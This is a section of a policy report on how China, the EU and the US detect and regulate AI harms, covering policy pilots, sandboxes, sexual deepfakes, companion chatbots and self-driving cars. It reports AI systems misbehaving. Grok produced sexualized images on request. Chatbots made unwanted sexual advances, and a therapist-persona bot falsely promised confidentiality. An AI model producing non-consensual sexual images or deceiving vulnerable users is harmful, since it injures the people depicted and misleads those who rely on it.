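A pilot should produce the evidence that ordinary use of stents in Europe did not, because someone studies the results at a few sites before general use begins. China has piloted more public policies than almost any other country, so its record is a good test of how well governments learn from pilots.

### From a few sites to the whole country

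The Chinese Communist Party began piloting in the 1940s because it was too weak to carry out land reform everywhere at once. It adjusted the policy as it moved from one region to the next. In the 1980s and 1990s Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun made the method a standard part of economic reform.

A Chinese ministry usually starts a pilot by publishing guidelines and choosing provinces, which then choose cities or counties. Each site writes its own plan. If the ministry likes the results, it adds sites in further rounds, promotes the best ones as models and finally issues a national policy. Otherwise it stops adding sites, usually without announcing that the policy has failed.

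Sebastian Heilmann, a German political scientist, calls China's approach to policy trials "experimentation under hierarchy". His *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008) explains that local officials have room to try things but Beijing keeps ultimate control. Senior leaders can protect or stop a local trial and decide whether it spreads, according to his *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (2009). That paper attributes much of China's adaptability to the mix of local tinkering and long-term national priorities.

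*Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (Heilmann, 2008) found that pilots spurred learning and growth where political elites could gain from new private or foreign business. Pilots largely failed to deliver social goods, which needed public scrutiny and strict enforcement from Beijing. Catching the harms of AI also requires both, and local officials who want to attract AI companies gain little from finding fault with them.

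### What 633 experiments showed

Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, studied the method on a much larger scale, using 19,812 government documents to identify 633 experiments that 98 central bodies started between 1980 and 2020. The average experiment lasted 2.25 years. The central government turned 53.9% of them into national policies and let the rest lapse, so the pilots did eliminate many ideas. But for 30.7% of the experiments, it had published a timetable for national rollout before the trial began.

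China's planning commission says pilot sites should be "fairly representative". Wang and Yang checked this by comparing income per person at the pilot sites and elsewhere in the year before each experiment. The pilot sites were richer on average in 80.7% of the experiments, and the gap was statistically significant in about half of all experiments.

Simple policies were tested at unrepresentative sites about as often as complex ones, which suggests that ministries did not choose rich places only because those places often have more capable governments. The bias toward rich places was also larger when Beijing had not committed to a rollout, which is when it had the most to learn.

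Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias to incentives such as promotion prospects and personal connections. Local officials who took part in a successful experiment had a 22.3% higher chance of promotion, while a failed one brought no such gain. When a new minister had once worked in a province, the number of experiments the ministry assigned there rose by 28.8%.

Local governments also put more effort into trials than into the national rollouts that followed. Counties running a trial spent almost 5% more in the policy area being tested, and the increase was larger where the local leader had better prospects of promotion. When the same policies went national, other counties did not raise their spending.

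A ministry could allow for all this when it judged the results. To test whether ministries did so, Wang and Yang looked at changes unrelated to the policy on trial. Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland for building, and the amount depends partly on the slope of the land and on national interest rates. When these factors doubled a pilot county's land revenue in a year, the chance that Beijing adopted the policy rose by 2.9 percentage points. A new local leader with career incentives one standard deviation stronger raised it by 7.1 points.

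The obvious interpretation is that ministries credited the policy with results that extra money and effort had produced, though ambitious officials might also have lobbied better for it. Either way, luck at the pilot sites influenced national policy. The effects are modest compared with the 53.9% adoption rate, so luck was far from the main influence on adoption. However, the policies' measured effect on local growth fell by 74% once they spread beyond the pilot sites. Wang and Yang (2025) reported the same three biases, in site selection, effort and interpretation, in the Journal of Political Economy version.

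### How far this applies to AI

The experiments tested policies such as carbon trading and simpler business licensing. Wang and Yang measured their success by economic growth and didn't count injuries or unfair decisions, so the study can't show how often pilots fail to detect harm. It also leaves out local trials that Beijing never endorsed, and doesn't estimate whether China would have done better without pilots.

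The same incentives apply to AI trials. A city that hosts a trial wants it to succeed, and so does the company running it. Both can choose favorable conditions, for example by testing a diagnostic tool in a hospital with excellent records and assigning extra staff to correct the tool's mistakes. The trial would then overstate the benefits and understate the harm. AI software also changes quickly, so by the end of a 2.25-year pilot, the tested version may no longer be sold.

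The CAC applied its five AI rules nationwide from the start. Pilots matter more in sectors such as finance and self-driving cars, where Wang and colleagues describe rules that began as local trials and became national standards.

China may also be learning less from its localities than it used to. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traced policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80% of new policy ideas began locally, but after 2013 local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word. Top-down industrial policies suited local economies 18% to 22% less well. For example, central orders led provinces with little wind to build unprofitable wind farms.

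Others doubt that experimentation has declined. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, which draws on two cities' attempts to attract foreign investment, argues that experimenting has become obligatory under Xi Jinping. Liu and Huang (2025), in *Institutionalized trial and error*, found that the rural reform zones had acquired formal procedures for selecting and evaluating sites since 2010. Of the 226 projects launched there by 2019, 144 directly affected state or provincial legislation. But officials who must run experiments have little reason to report failures, and a project can affect legislation even if its results are misread.

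### Peer-to-peer lending

China has also let some new businesses spread nationwide without a pilot and regulated them afterwards. The costliest example is peer-to-peer lending, in which websites match savers with people and small firms that want loans. The first major platform opened in 2007. The sector had almost no specific rules until July 2015, although the banking regulator had circulated a notice about its risks in 2011.

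Officials had a reason to be lenient with peer-to-peer lending platforms, because state-owned banks preferred to lend to state companies and large private ones. Nearly 60% of the members surveyed on one early platform had never borrowed before, according to *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation* (Chen, Deakin and colleagues, 2021). Officials also believed they could close the industry if things went wrong, according to *Lessons from the rise and fall of Chinese peer-to-peer lending* (Chen, Kavuri and Milne, 2021). Deng Xiaoping had defended stock markets in the same way, saying that China could close them and reopen them later.

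Many platforms went beyond matching lenders with borrowers. They guaranteed lenders' money without the capital to cover the guarantees, and some repaid old lenders with new lenders' deposits. The table combines figures and dates from the two papers.

| Year | Loans made that year ($ billion) | Failed platforms to date | Loans trapped in them to date (billion yuan) | Regulators' main step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
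| 2014 | 24 | 395 | 7 | None specific to the sector |
| 2015 | 98 | 1,686 | 17 | First guidelines, in July |
| 2016 | 201 | 3,407 | 27 | Banks must hold customers' money from April; main rules in August |
| 2017 | 328 | 4,129 | 33 | Platforms must tell lenders more about borrowers |
| 2018 | 208 | 5,417 | 177 | Inspections with a 108-question checklist |

In December 2015 a platform called Ezubao collapsed. About 95% of its investment projects were fake, and nearly a million people lost more than 50 billion yuan between them. Thousands protested in the streets.

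How long regulators took to respond depends on what counts as the first official finding. The main rules came five years after the 2011 notice, about 20 months after the end of 2014, by which time 395 platforms had failed, and only eight months after Ezubao's collapse. Detection was poor throughout. A local official told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that even in 2015 the banking regulator knew little about what the platforms were doing.

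Most of the recorded damage came after the rules. Lending grew by another 63% in 2017, and platforms that failed after 2016 held about 85% of the trapped loans in the table. The table evidently omits Ezubao, because Ezubao alone had more victims than the 272,000 investors counted for 2015. Even if its 50 billion yuan were added, platforms that failed after 2016 would still hold about two-thirds of the money.

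The way officials introduced the rules made things worse. Platforms had to register, but the requirements kept changing, and a lawyer in Shenzhen said registration there seemed to need approval from seven departments. Large banks were reluctant to hold the customers' money. Some borrowers may have stopped repaying because they expected their platform to close before it could sue them. As with Europe's device certificates, firms could not meet a new requirement because the institutions they depended on were not ready.

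Chinese officials were right that they could close the peer-to-peer lending industry, but closing it did not return investors' money. No platforms were left by November 27, 2020, according to Huang's *Why Did the Peer-to-Peer Lending Market Fail in China*. That August, the regulator had said investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan, or about $115 billion (Bloomberg, *China's Peer-to-Peer Lending Purge Leaves $115 Billion in Losses*). Police had recovered just over 80 billion yuan by February 2021, according to Tang's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021).

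Britain regulated the same business much earlier in its growth. From April 2014, its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) required platforms to obtain authorization, hold minimum capital and protect clients' money. British platforms lent about $2 billion that year, roughly a hundredth of what Chinese platforms lent in the year of China's main rules. The British market tripled by 2018, so early rules did not destroy it, although some platforms still failed. Britain already had a financial regulator with the staff and powers to supervise small lenders, which many countries lack.

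### Mobile payments and county budgets

China handled mobile payments better. Alipay, the online retailer Alibaba's payment service, began in 2004 without a license of its own. In 2010 the central bank required payment companies to obtain licenses and keep customers' money separate from their own. The companies could still earn interest on that money, and between 2017 and 2019 the central bank made them move it into accounts it controlled. Meanwhile, payments by phone spread to hundreds of millions of people.

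An official in Wenzhou told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that the central bank had supported the growth of payments while controlling the risk to the financial system. That is one official's opinion, and payments are easier to make safe than loans because the company holds the money only briefly. Still, the central bank acted on the most dangerous feature, custody of other people's money, before the service became huge. Peer-to-peer lenders faced an equivalent rule only in 2016, when the market was close to its peak.

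A formal pilot can also reveal a bad policy if it lasts long enough and includes ordinary places. Between 2002 and 2015, China tested a reform that let provinces deal directly with counties on budgets, bypassing the cities in between. The first sites were much richer than average, and richer counties gained from the reform. Later rounds included many poorer counties, whose economies did worse than they would have without it. Wang and Yang estimate that the reform would have had no net effect nationwide.

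The government ended the experiment without adopting the reform. It is unclear whether the harm to poorer counties was the reason. By then 1,246 counties, a large part of the country, had taken part, and the policy had hurt many of them. Including a few poor counties in the first round would have produced the same evidence with much less harm.

### The British financial sandbox

A regulatory sandbox applies to individual firms instead of places. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the best-known one in 2016. Firms apply with a new product, and those accepted test it on a limited number of real customers, usually for up to six months. The FCA can grant a restricted license or waive some of its rules. It also agrees on safeguards with each firm, such as money set aside for compensation and a plan for winding down the test.

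Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, studied whether joining the sandbox run by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) helped firms raise money. The FCA admitted firms in batches, so the economists could compare those already in the sandbox with similar firms that joined later or not at all. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital over the next two years and were about 50% more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive.

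Comparing firms that joined at different times removes some of the bias that comes from the FCA choosing promising applicants, but probably not all of it. The gain may also come from investors treating admission as a sign of quality. That would be useful if the FCA judged firms well, but would draw money to weak firms if it didn't.

Much less is known about how sandboxes affect customers. The study measured funding, survival and patents, but a test of consumer protection would have to compare complaints or losses. In 2017 the FCA reported that about 90% of the first firms to complete testing were moving towards a wider launch. The rate could be that high because of careful selection or because hardly any firm could fail the tests. The study is therefore good evidence that a sandbox helps new firms, but it does not show whether a sandbox catches harmful products.

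### AI sandboxes in 2026

EU countries now have until August 2027 to open their AI sandboxes. Under the AI Act, a provider agrees a test plan with the national authority. The authority can't fine a provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but the provider must still compensate anyone it harms. If serious risks appear, the authority can suspend the test. At the end, the authority writes a report that the provider can use as evidence in its conformity assessment.

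Spain started its sandbox ahead of the deadline. In 2025 it chose 12 high-risk systems for a first round, and it published compliance guides based on the experience. This helps companies interpret the Act, but it mostly shows them how to comply. A biased hiring tool could pass through such a sandbox with excellent documentation if nobody tracked what happened to the applicants.

European sandboxes are voluntary for companies, so they will probably attract firms that expect to do well. Wang and Yang found the same tendency in China, where pilot sites were less representative when local governments could volunteer. The Commission will need to allow for this if it uses evidence from sandboxes in its yearly reviews.

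American states have opened sandboxes too. Since January 2026, Texas has let companies test AI systems for up to 36 months, during which it waives some state rules and requires quarterly reports. Utah can relax its rules for individual companies by agreement. In January 2026 it began letting the company Doctronic use AI to renew some prescriptions, with physicians checking the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

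Having physicians check the first 250 renewals is better than waiting for complaints. It would probably catch frequent mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. If the software made a dangerous mistake once in every 100 renewals, there would be only an 8% chance that the first 250 contained none. If it did so once in every 1,000, the chance would be 78%. Even if the physicians found no mistakes, the state would need to keep collecting data after they stopped checking.

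### How to design a pilot that can catch harm

A pilot that misses harm can be worse than immediate release, as the worked example showed. The Chinese record suggests that the choice of sites matters most at the start. A ministry testing a hiring tool could list all the employers willing to use it, group them by size and industry, and draw the pilot sites at random from each group. Volunteers would still differ from other employers, but the company selling the tool could not pick its best customers as pilot sites.

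The ministry would also need data on the people affected. For the hiring tool, it would need a record of everyone the tool ranked, including those it rejected, and a comparison with similar employers that did not use it. The evaluator should be independent of the company and the officials who sponsored the pilot. The ministry should also keep the pilot's budget and staff at a level it could afford nationally, or the results will fade as they did in China.

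Finally, the ministry has to be able to end the trial. It can write down in advance what result would end it, such as a gap between men's and women's rejection rates that exceeds a set size and that employers can't justify. It can also cap the number of users until it has seen the results, so that ending the trial doesn't strand millions of people. Peer-to-peer lending had no cap, and by 2018 a sudden halt would have trapped most of the money lent. Publishing the results of failed trials would also help, because China's ministries seldom announce that a pilot has failed, which makes it easier for another ministry or city to repeat the mistake.

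## Sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots: how fast each jurisdiction responded

No government piloted AI image generators or companion chatbots before the public could use them, so their harms came to light in ordinary use. China, the EU and the US had to deal with similar products within the same few years.

Governments rarely issue a formal finding of harm, so the timelines below count the first bill, draft rule, investigation or order aimed at the harm as the first official step. For each harm, the timelines start on the same date in every jurisdiction, because the products were online almost everywhere.

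### Sexual deepfakes since 2017

In December 2017 the technology site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" was using AI to put actresses' faces into pornographic videos. DeepNude, an app released in June 2019, let people without technical skill turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its developer withdrew it within days, but copies and imitators spread.

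US states acted first. A Virginia legislator filed a bill in January 2019, and from that July the state's ban on sharing intimate images without consent also covered fakes. A California law that let victims sue the people responsible took effect in January 2020. But victims often can't find out who made or posted an image. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney instead sued the operators of 16 "undressing" websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months.

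Congress took much longer. Its first bill to cover sexual deepfakes, in June 2019, did not pass. The Take It Down Act became law on May 19, 2025, more than a year after fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. It makes publishing intimate images without consent a federal crime, whether the images are real or made with AI. Platforms got an extra year to prepare. They must now remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and people can report those that don't, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Platforms must also remove copies, according to Hays Post's *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026).

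Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that 48 hours leaves platforms little time to check a complaint, so they may delete lawful images to be safe. These mistaken deletions would be hard to count.

China's criminal code already punished people who made or sold obscene material for profit, and prosecutors have used it against sellers of face-swapped pornography. But that law protects public morals more than the person in the picture, and it applies even if everyone shown consented. Since January 2021, the Civil Code has given victims a clearer claim of their own by banning the use of technology to falsify someone's likeness. The deep synthesis rule, which followed two years later, requires labels and makes services that edit faces or voices prompt users to get the consent of the person concerned. In April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against AI misuse that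 named "one-click undressing" tools among its targets.

The EU started later, in March 2022, when the Commission proposed making it a crime to share sexual deepfakes as part of a directive on violence against women. Legislators adopted the directive in May 2024, but member states have until June 2027 to write it into national law. The AI Act of 2024 only required deepfakes to be labelled, and a label does little to help a person shown naked in one.

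In late December 2025, X users discovered that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. The Take It Down Act's removal duty would not take effect for months, and the EU had no ban on such tools. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

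### The EU's ban on "nudification" apps

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not include a ban on nudification apps. The Council and Parliament each added one in March 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and it has applied since December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

The European Union's ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Nobody may sell an AI system intended to produce either. A general image generator is also illegal if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification and its provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals of the amending law mention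 safeguards such as filters, training the model to refuse, and ways to report abuse. They exclude cartoonish images from the ban, as well as medical uses and virtual fitting rooms if the person consents.

Under this test, Grok would probably have been illegal in early January 2026, because ordinary requests produced the images. A provider isn't automatically in breach if a user defeats good safeguards with an elaborate trick, but it must correct misuse that it observes or that people report. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

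The ban also applies to companies and public bodies that use a system to make such images. It doesn't cover a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, because the AI Act exempts personal, non-professional use. Whether that is a crime depends on national law, which may not cover it everywhere until the directive's 2027 deadline.

The ban's wording does not make clear to companies which safeguards are enough. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, five weeks after the ban began, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

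The digital-rights network EDRi complains in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's yearly review. EDRi is right about the procedure, but the review would have been slower. Negotiators had agreed on the ban by early May, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), before the Commission had published its first review. The EU acted quickly mainly because it was already negotiating a bill to amend the AI Act when the Grok scandal broke.

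| Sexual deepfakes (clock starts December 2017) | First official step | Rule adopted | In force | Action against sites or tools | Detection lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states (Virginia first) | Bill, January 2019 | March 2019 | July 2019 | San Francisco lawsuit, August 2024 | 13 months | 6 months |
| China, Civil Code | Draft, April 2019 | May 2020 | January 2021 | Mainly private lawsuits | 16 months | 21 months |
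| China, deep synthesis rule | Same | November 2022 | January 2023 | Campaign, April 2025 | 16 months | 45 months |
| US, federal | Bill, June 2019 | May 2025 | May 2025; platforms, May 2026 | FTC warning letters, May 2026 | 18 months | 71 months |
| EU ban | Proposed directive, March 2022 | July 2026 | December 2026 | Too early | 51 months | 57 months |

The US has both the shortest and the longest response lags. The EU took nine years, although its ban took less than nine months to go from the Council's draft to application. China responded more slowly than Virginia but faster than the EU, and more than two years passed between its deep synthesis rule and a campaign that singled out undressing tools.

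### Companion chatbots: Italy acts early

A companion chatbot plays a character, such as a friend or romantic partner, in conversations that can continue for months. In January 2023 Motherboard reported complaints that one of them, Replika, was making unwanted sexual advances to users. On February 2 Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika's American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data. The authority said the app had no real age check and could harm children and emotionally fragile people. It also said Luka had no legal basis for using children's data, because children can't make a valid contract.

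The authority suspended its order in June 2023 on condition that Luka made changes. It continued to investigate, found that the age checks were still inadequate, and fined the company €5 million in April 2025. This is a good example of adaptive enforcement, since a quick interim order gave the authority time to investigate properly. But data-protection law deals with consent, age and legal basis, and does little to address compulsive chatbot use by adults.

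Fast restrictions also hurt some users. Luka removed Replika's erotic role-play for everyone that February, and adults who had relied on a character for years described the change as a bereavement.

### Deaths, lawsuits and a bankruptcy in the United States

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. His mother sued the company that October. In December the Texas attorney general opened an investigation, and other families also sued. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the mother's claims and allowed her to argue that the app was a defective product.

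Some cases involve general-purpose chatbots rather than companion apps. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT before his suicide. A rule limited to services sold as companions could miss cases like his.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots for harm to children. The inquiry imposed no safety duties. The White House's nonbinding framework suggests requiring features that lower the risk of self-harm among minors (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*).

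States moved faster. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companion chatbots to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties, with stricter ones for minors, and lets injured users sue. From July 2027, it will also require operators to report each year on how often they refer users to crisis services.

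Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, before either law applied. The lawsuits, the FTC inquiry and the coming laws probably all contributed to the decision. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with several families. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month.

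Character.ai, which investors had once valued at over $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). At the auction in December, a new company called Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the intellectual property and certain legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The larger bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

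Anyone who brings a claim against Character.AI now has to compete with its other creditors. Shavell's model predicts this weakness of liability when a company has few assets. The families who sued early were better placed, partly because Google could pay.

The bankruptcy also created a new risk, because users' conversations were among the assets for sale. Harrison Dupré reports that the attorneys general of 42 states and territories tried to block the sale, which they said covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The company has since said it won't transfer the accounts or data of under-18s. Some users had good reason to think their chats were private. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, reports that when two consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist, it promised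 that whatever they shared would stay confidential.

### The gap in the AI Act

Italy acted within weeks, but the EU still has no rule specifically for companion chatbots. Since August 2026, providers have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The AI Act also bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their age, but only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Either is difficult to prove when dependence develops over months.

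The high-risk tier covers companions only incidentally, because Annex III lists AI that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a voice. A companion that detects sadness in a user's voice will therefore face the high-risk duties from December 2027, but one that detects it in typed messages won't. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions. In its May 2026 review, the Commission promised only to keep monitoring them.

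### China's rules on human-like services

The CAC published draft rules on December 27, 2025, and issued the final version with four other departments on April 10, 2026. The rules took effect on July 15. The draft covered any service that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with people. The final version covers only "sustained" emotional interaction and excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research.

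Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties:

| Subject | What providers must do |
|---|---|
| Dependence | Not flatter users excessively or encourage dependence; remind users who show signs of it that they are talking to an AI, and tell them after every two hours of continuous use |
| Minors | Offer them no virtual partners or relatives; get a guardian's consent for other companions if the child is under 14; let parents see summaries of use, block characters and limit spending |
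| Crisis | Respond to extreme emotion with calming content and encouragement to seek help; if a life is at risk, step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
| Data | Let users copy and delete their chats; not pass them to others without explicit consent, unless the law provides otherwise |
| Review | Send the provincial internet office a safety assessment before launch, and again at one million registered or 100,000 monthly users |

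The Chinese rules deal with dependence far more directly than the American laws, and their data clause would probably have obstructed a sale like Character.AI's. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation endangers someone's life and has harmful consequences, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation of Human-Like AI Interaction Services*, an article in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal, object that the rules leave some core terms unclear and use a single standard to decide who is vulnerable. They want the rules to consider mental state as well. Their objection to the single standard is sound, because the extra protections go to children and the elderly, but a lonely 30-year-old with depression may be just as likely to become dependent on a chatbot. The crisis duties cover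 adults too, but only once the danger is obvious.

The rules had a large effect before they applied. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced they would switch off user-created characters by July 15, and Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, which led users to protest over lost chat histories (China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026)). Many of those characters were presumably harmless. The companies may have decided that checking millions of them would cost more than the feature was worth, and so removed products that a rule meant to limit dependence didn't forbid.

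China's companion chatbot rules are the most detailed, but New York's law came into force eight months earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, nevertheless calls the Chinese rules the world's first such framework.

| Companion chatbots (clock starts January 2023) | First official step | Rule or order adopted | In force | Enforcement | Detection lag | Response lag |
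|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Order, February 2023 | February 2023 | February 2023 | €5 million fine, April 2025 | Under 1 month | None |
| US states (New York first) | Texas investigation, December 2024 | May 2025 | November 2025 | Kentucky lawsuit under older laws, January 2026 | 23 months | 11 months |
| US, federal | FTC inquiry, September 2025 | None | None | None | 32 months | Still running |
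| China | Draft, December 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 | Companies withdrew features in advance | 35 months | 7 months |
| EU-wide | No specific rule | None | None | None | Not measurable | Still running |

China was slow to start regulating companion chatbots but finished quickly. In September 2025 a Shanghai court had already sentenced two developers of a companion app, Alien Chat, to prison for producing obscene material for profit. As with deepfakes, the first cases concerned obscenity, and protection for users came later.

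### Whether the early rules reduced harm

The first deepfake laws did not stop the business from growing. The San Francisco defendants' sites drew their 200 million visits five years after Virginia's law. In July 2025 *Indicator*, a publication on online deception, counted 85 undressing sites that together had about 18.5 million visitors a month. Virginia's and California's laws targeted the people who make and share images, and the sites that supplied the tools kept operating. San Francisco's suit had more effect on the sites it targeted. By mid-2025 about ten of the 16 had gone offline or become unavailable in California, but new sites are cheap to open.

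Pressure on a single large provider also had limited results. X restricted Grok's image tools in January 2026, but when Reuters reporters tested it afterwards, Grok still produced sexualized images in most of their attempts, even when the reporters said that the person had not consented. The EU's ban has been in force for only a few days, so its effects can't be measured yet. Unlike the early American laws, it covers the tools used to make the images.

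The CAC's figures are larger, with thousands of AI products punished in each campaign, but they count enforcement actions rather than people harmed. The total can rise because enforcement has improved or because abuse has spread.

The best outside evidence on companion chatbots comes from people posing as children. In 2025, after more than a year of publicity and lawsuits about Character.AI, researchers working with the campaign group ParentsTogether spent 50 hours on the service using accounts registered to minors. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The company announced its limits on minors the following month, and repeating the test would show whether they worked. Because campaigners choose what to count as harmful, the change between two tests would be more reliable than either total.

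In China the withdrawal of custom characters must have reduced exposure quickly, but it is unclear whether users are better off or have moved to smaller apps. The need for AI companionship is real, since over 20% of the more than 8,500 minors surveyed in 2025 said they wanted to chat only with AI, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Providers' safety assessments must cover users' ages, time spent and responses to emergencies. An evaluation would need this data, but the reports go to provincial officials, whereas California will publish data from its operators' reports. Supporting standards are also missing. Economic Information Daily's *New Rules on Human-Like AI Services Take Effect* (2026) quotes Fan Kefeng of China's electronics standards institute as saying that regulators need to work out more detailed supervision.

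### How far to trust the timelines

The way the lags are measured favors the United States. A single legislator can file an American bill, while a Commission proposal or a CAC draft needs an institution's approval, so the American detection lags look short. The table also records the fastest of the 50 states. Virginia has less than 3% of the country's population, and most Americans waited much longer. Italy's response similarly covered only part of the EU, while China's rules applied nationwide from the first day.

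The lags also depend on the starting dates. Measured from the Florida lawsuit in October 2024, China's detection lag for companion chatbots would fall from 35 months to 14. Starting from the first case reported inside each country would be worse, because censorship could make a country appear to respond faster. American courts publish complaints and American reporters read them, so a family's accusation can reach the national news in a day, while a Chinese family's may never become public. The small number of documented deaths linked to chatbots in China is therefore weak evidence of how many occurred.

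Deepfakes and companion chatbots are also unusual in that they have identifiable victims, many of them children, and hardly any politician defends the conduct. The legal response to them was therefore probably faster than average. The harm from biased hiring tools is less shocking. Mobley's suit against Workday began a year and a half before the Florida case, yet the EU and Colorado have both postponed the duties they impose on such tools.

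This section covers sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots because their harms turned out to be real and attracted attention. Choosing cases this way makes every early restriction look justified, a problem shared by the European Environment Agency's histories. A fair test would also include AI products that caused a scare and then proved harmless, and record how long each government took to lift its restrictions.

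## Self-driving cars under three systems

Police and insurers have recorded road crashes for decades, whereas dependence on a chatbot is hard to measure. Governments should therefore be able to judge the safety of self-driving cars better than that of most other AI products. False alarms also matter more for self-driving cars, because road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide and keeping out a system that drives better than people do could lead to more deaths.

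Driver-assistance systems and driverless systems need separate treatment. A driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road and remains responsible. A driverless system, such as a robotaxi, has nobody at the wheel. The crash rates of the two aren't comparable, because a human driver catches some of a driver-assistance system's mistakes.

### Three ways onto the road

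| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| New car models | The maker certifies its own vehicle | A national authority approves the type before sale | The industry ministry admits the model before sale |
| Driver-assistance software | No approval before sale | Part of the type approval | The maker submits technical data and test reports |
| Driverless cars | State permits, under rules that vary by state | Type approval, under 2022 rules that began with a limit of 1,500 cars of a type a year | City licenses for trials |
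| Software updates | The maker sends them without permission | Changes to approved features need a new or extended approval | Changes to the main technical data need a permit |
| Crash reports | To the federal regulator, within days | To the approval authority, normally once a year for driver assistance | To two ministries, within 24 or 48 hours |

The United States does most checks after cars are in use, while Europe does most of them before, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. US federal safety standards mainly cover hardware such as brakes and airbags, but since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial service.

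Chinese cities license robotaxis in stages, from road tests to trials with passengers and then paid service. Shanghai's official *Intelligent Connected Vehicle Development Report* (2026) lists robotaxis, heavy trucks, buses and self-parking cars among the city's trial operations. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology moves more slowly on cars sold to the public. In December 2025 it approved the first two models that can drive themselves under limited conditions, each on certain roads only, one in Beijing and the other in Chongqing.

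### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permission to run 300 driverless cars in San Francisco. In August 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) halved that number after a crash with a fire truck, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so it drove on and dragged her about 20 feet.

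The next day, Cruise gave NHTSA a video of the whole event, but its written report left out the dragging, as did the update it filed on October 11. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in writing on November 3. By then NHTSA had opened an investigation on October 16, and the California DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main reasons: the cars were not safe for the public, and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

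Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, and it then recalled all 950 copies of the software. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Testing on ordinary roads would almost never find a fault that rare, since even at the higher frequency a company would have to drive 30 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering it once. Tests on a track could have revealed it much sooner, but only if somebody had thought to place a dummy on the ground in front of the car.

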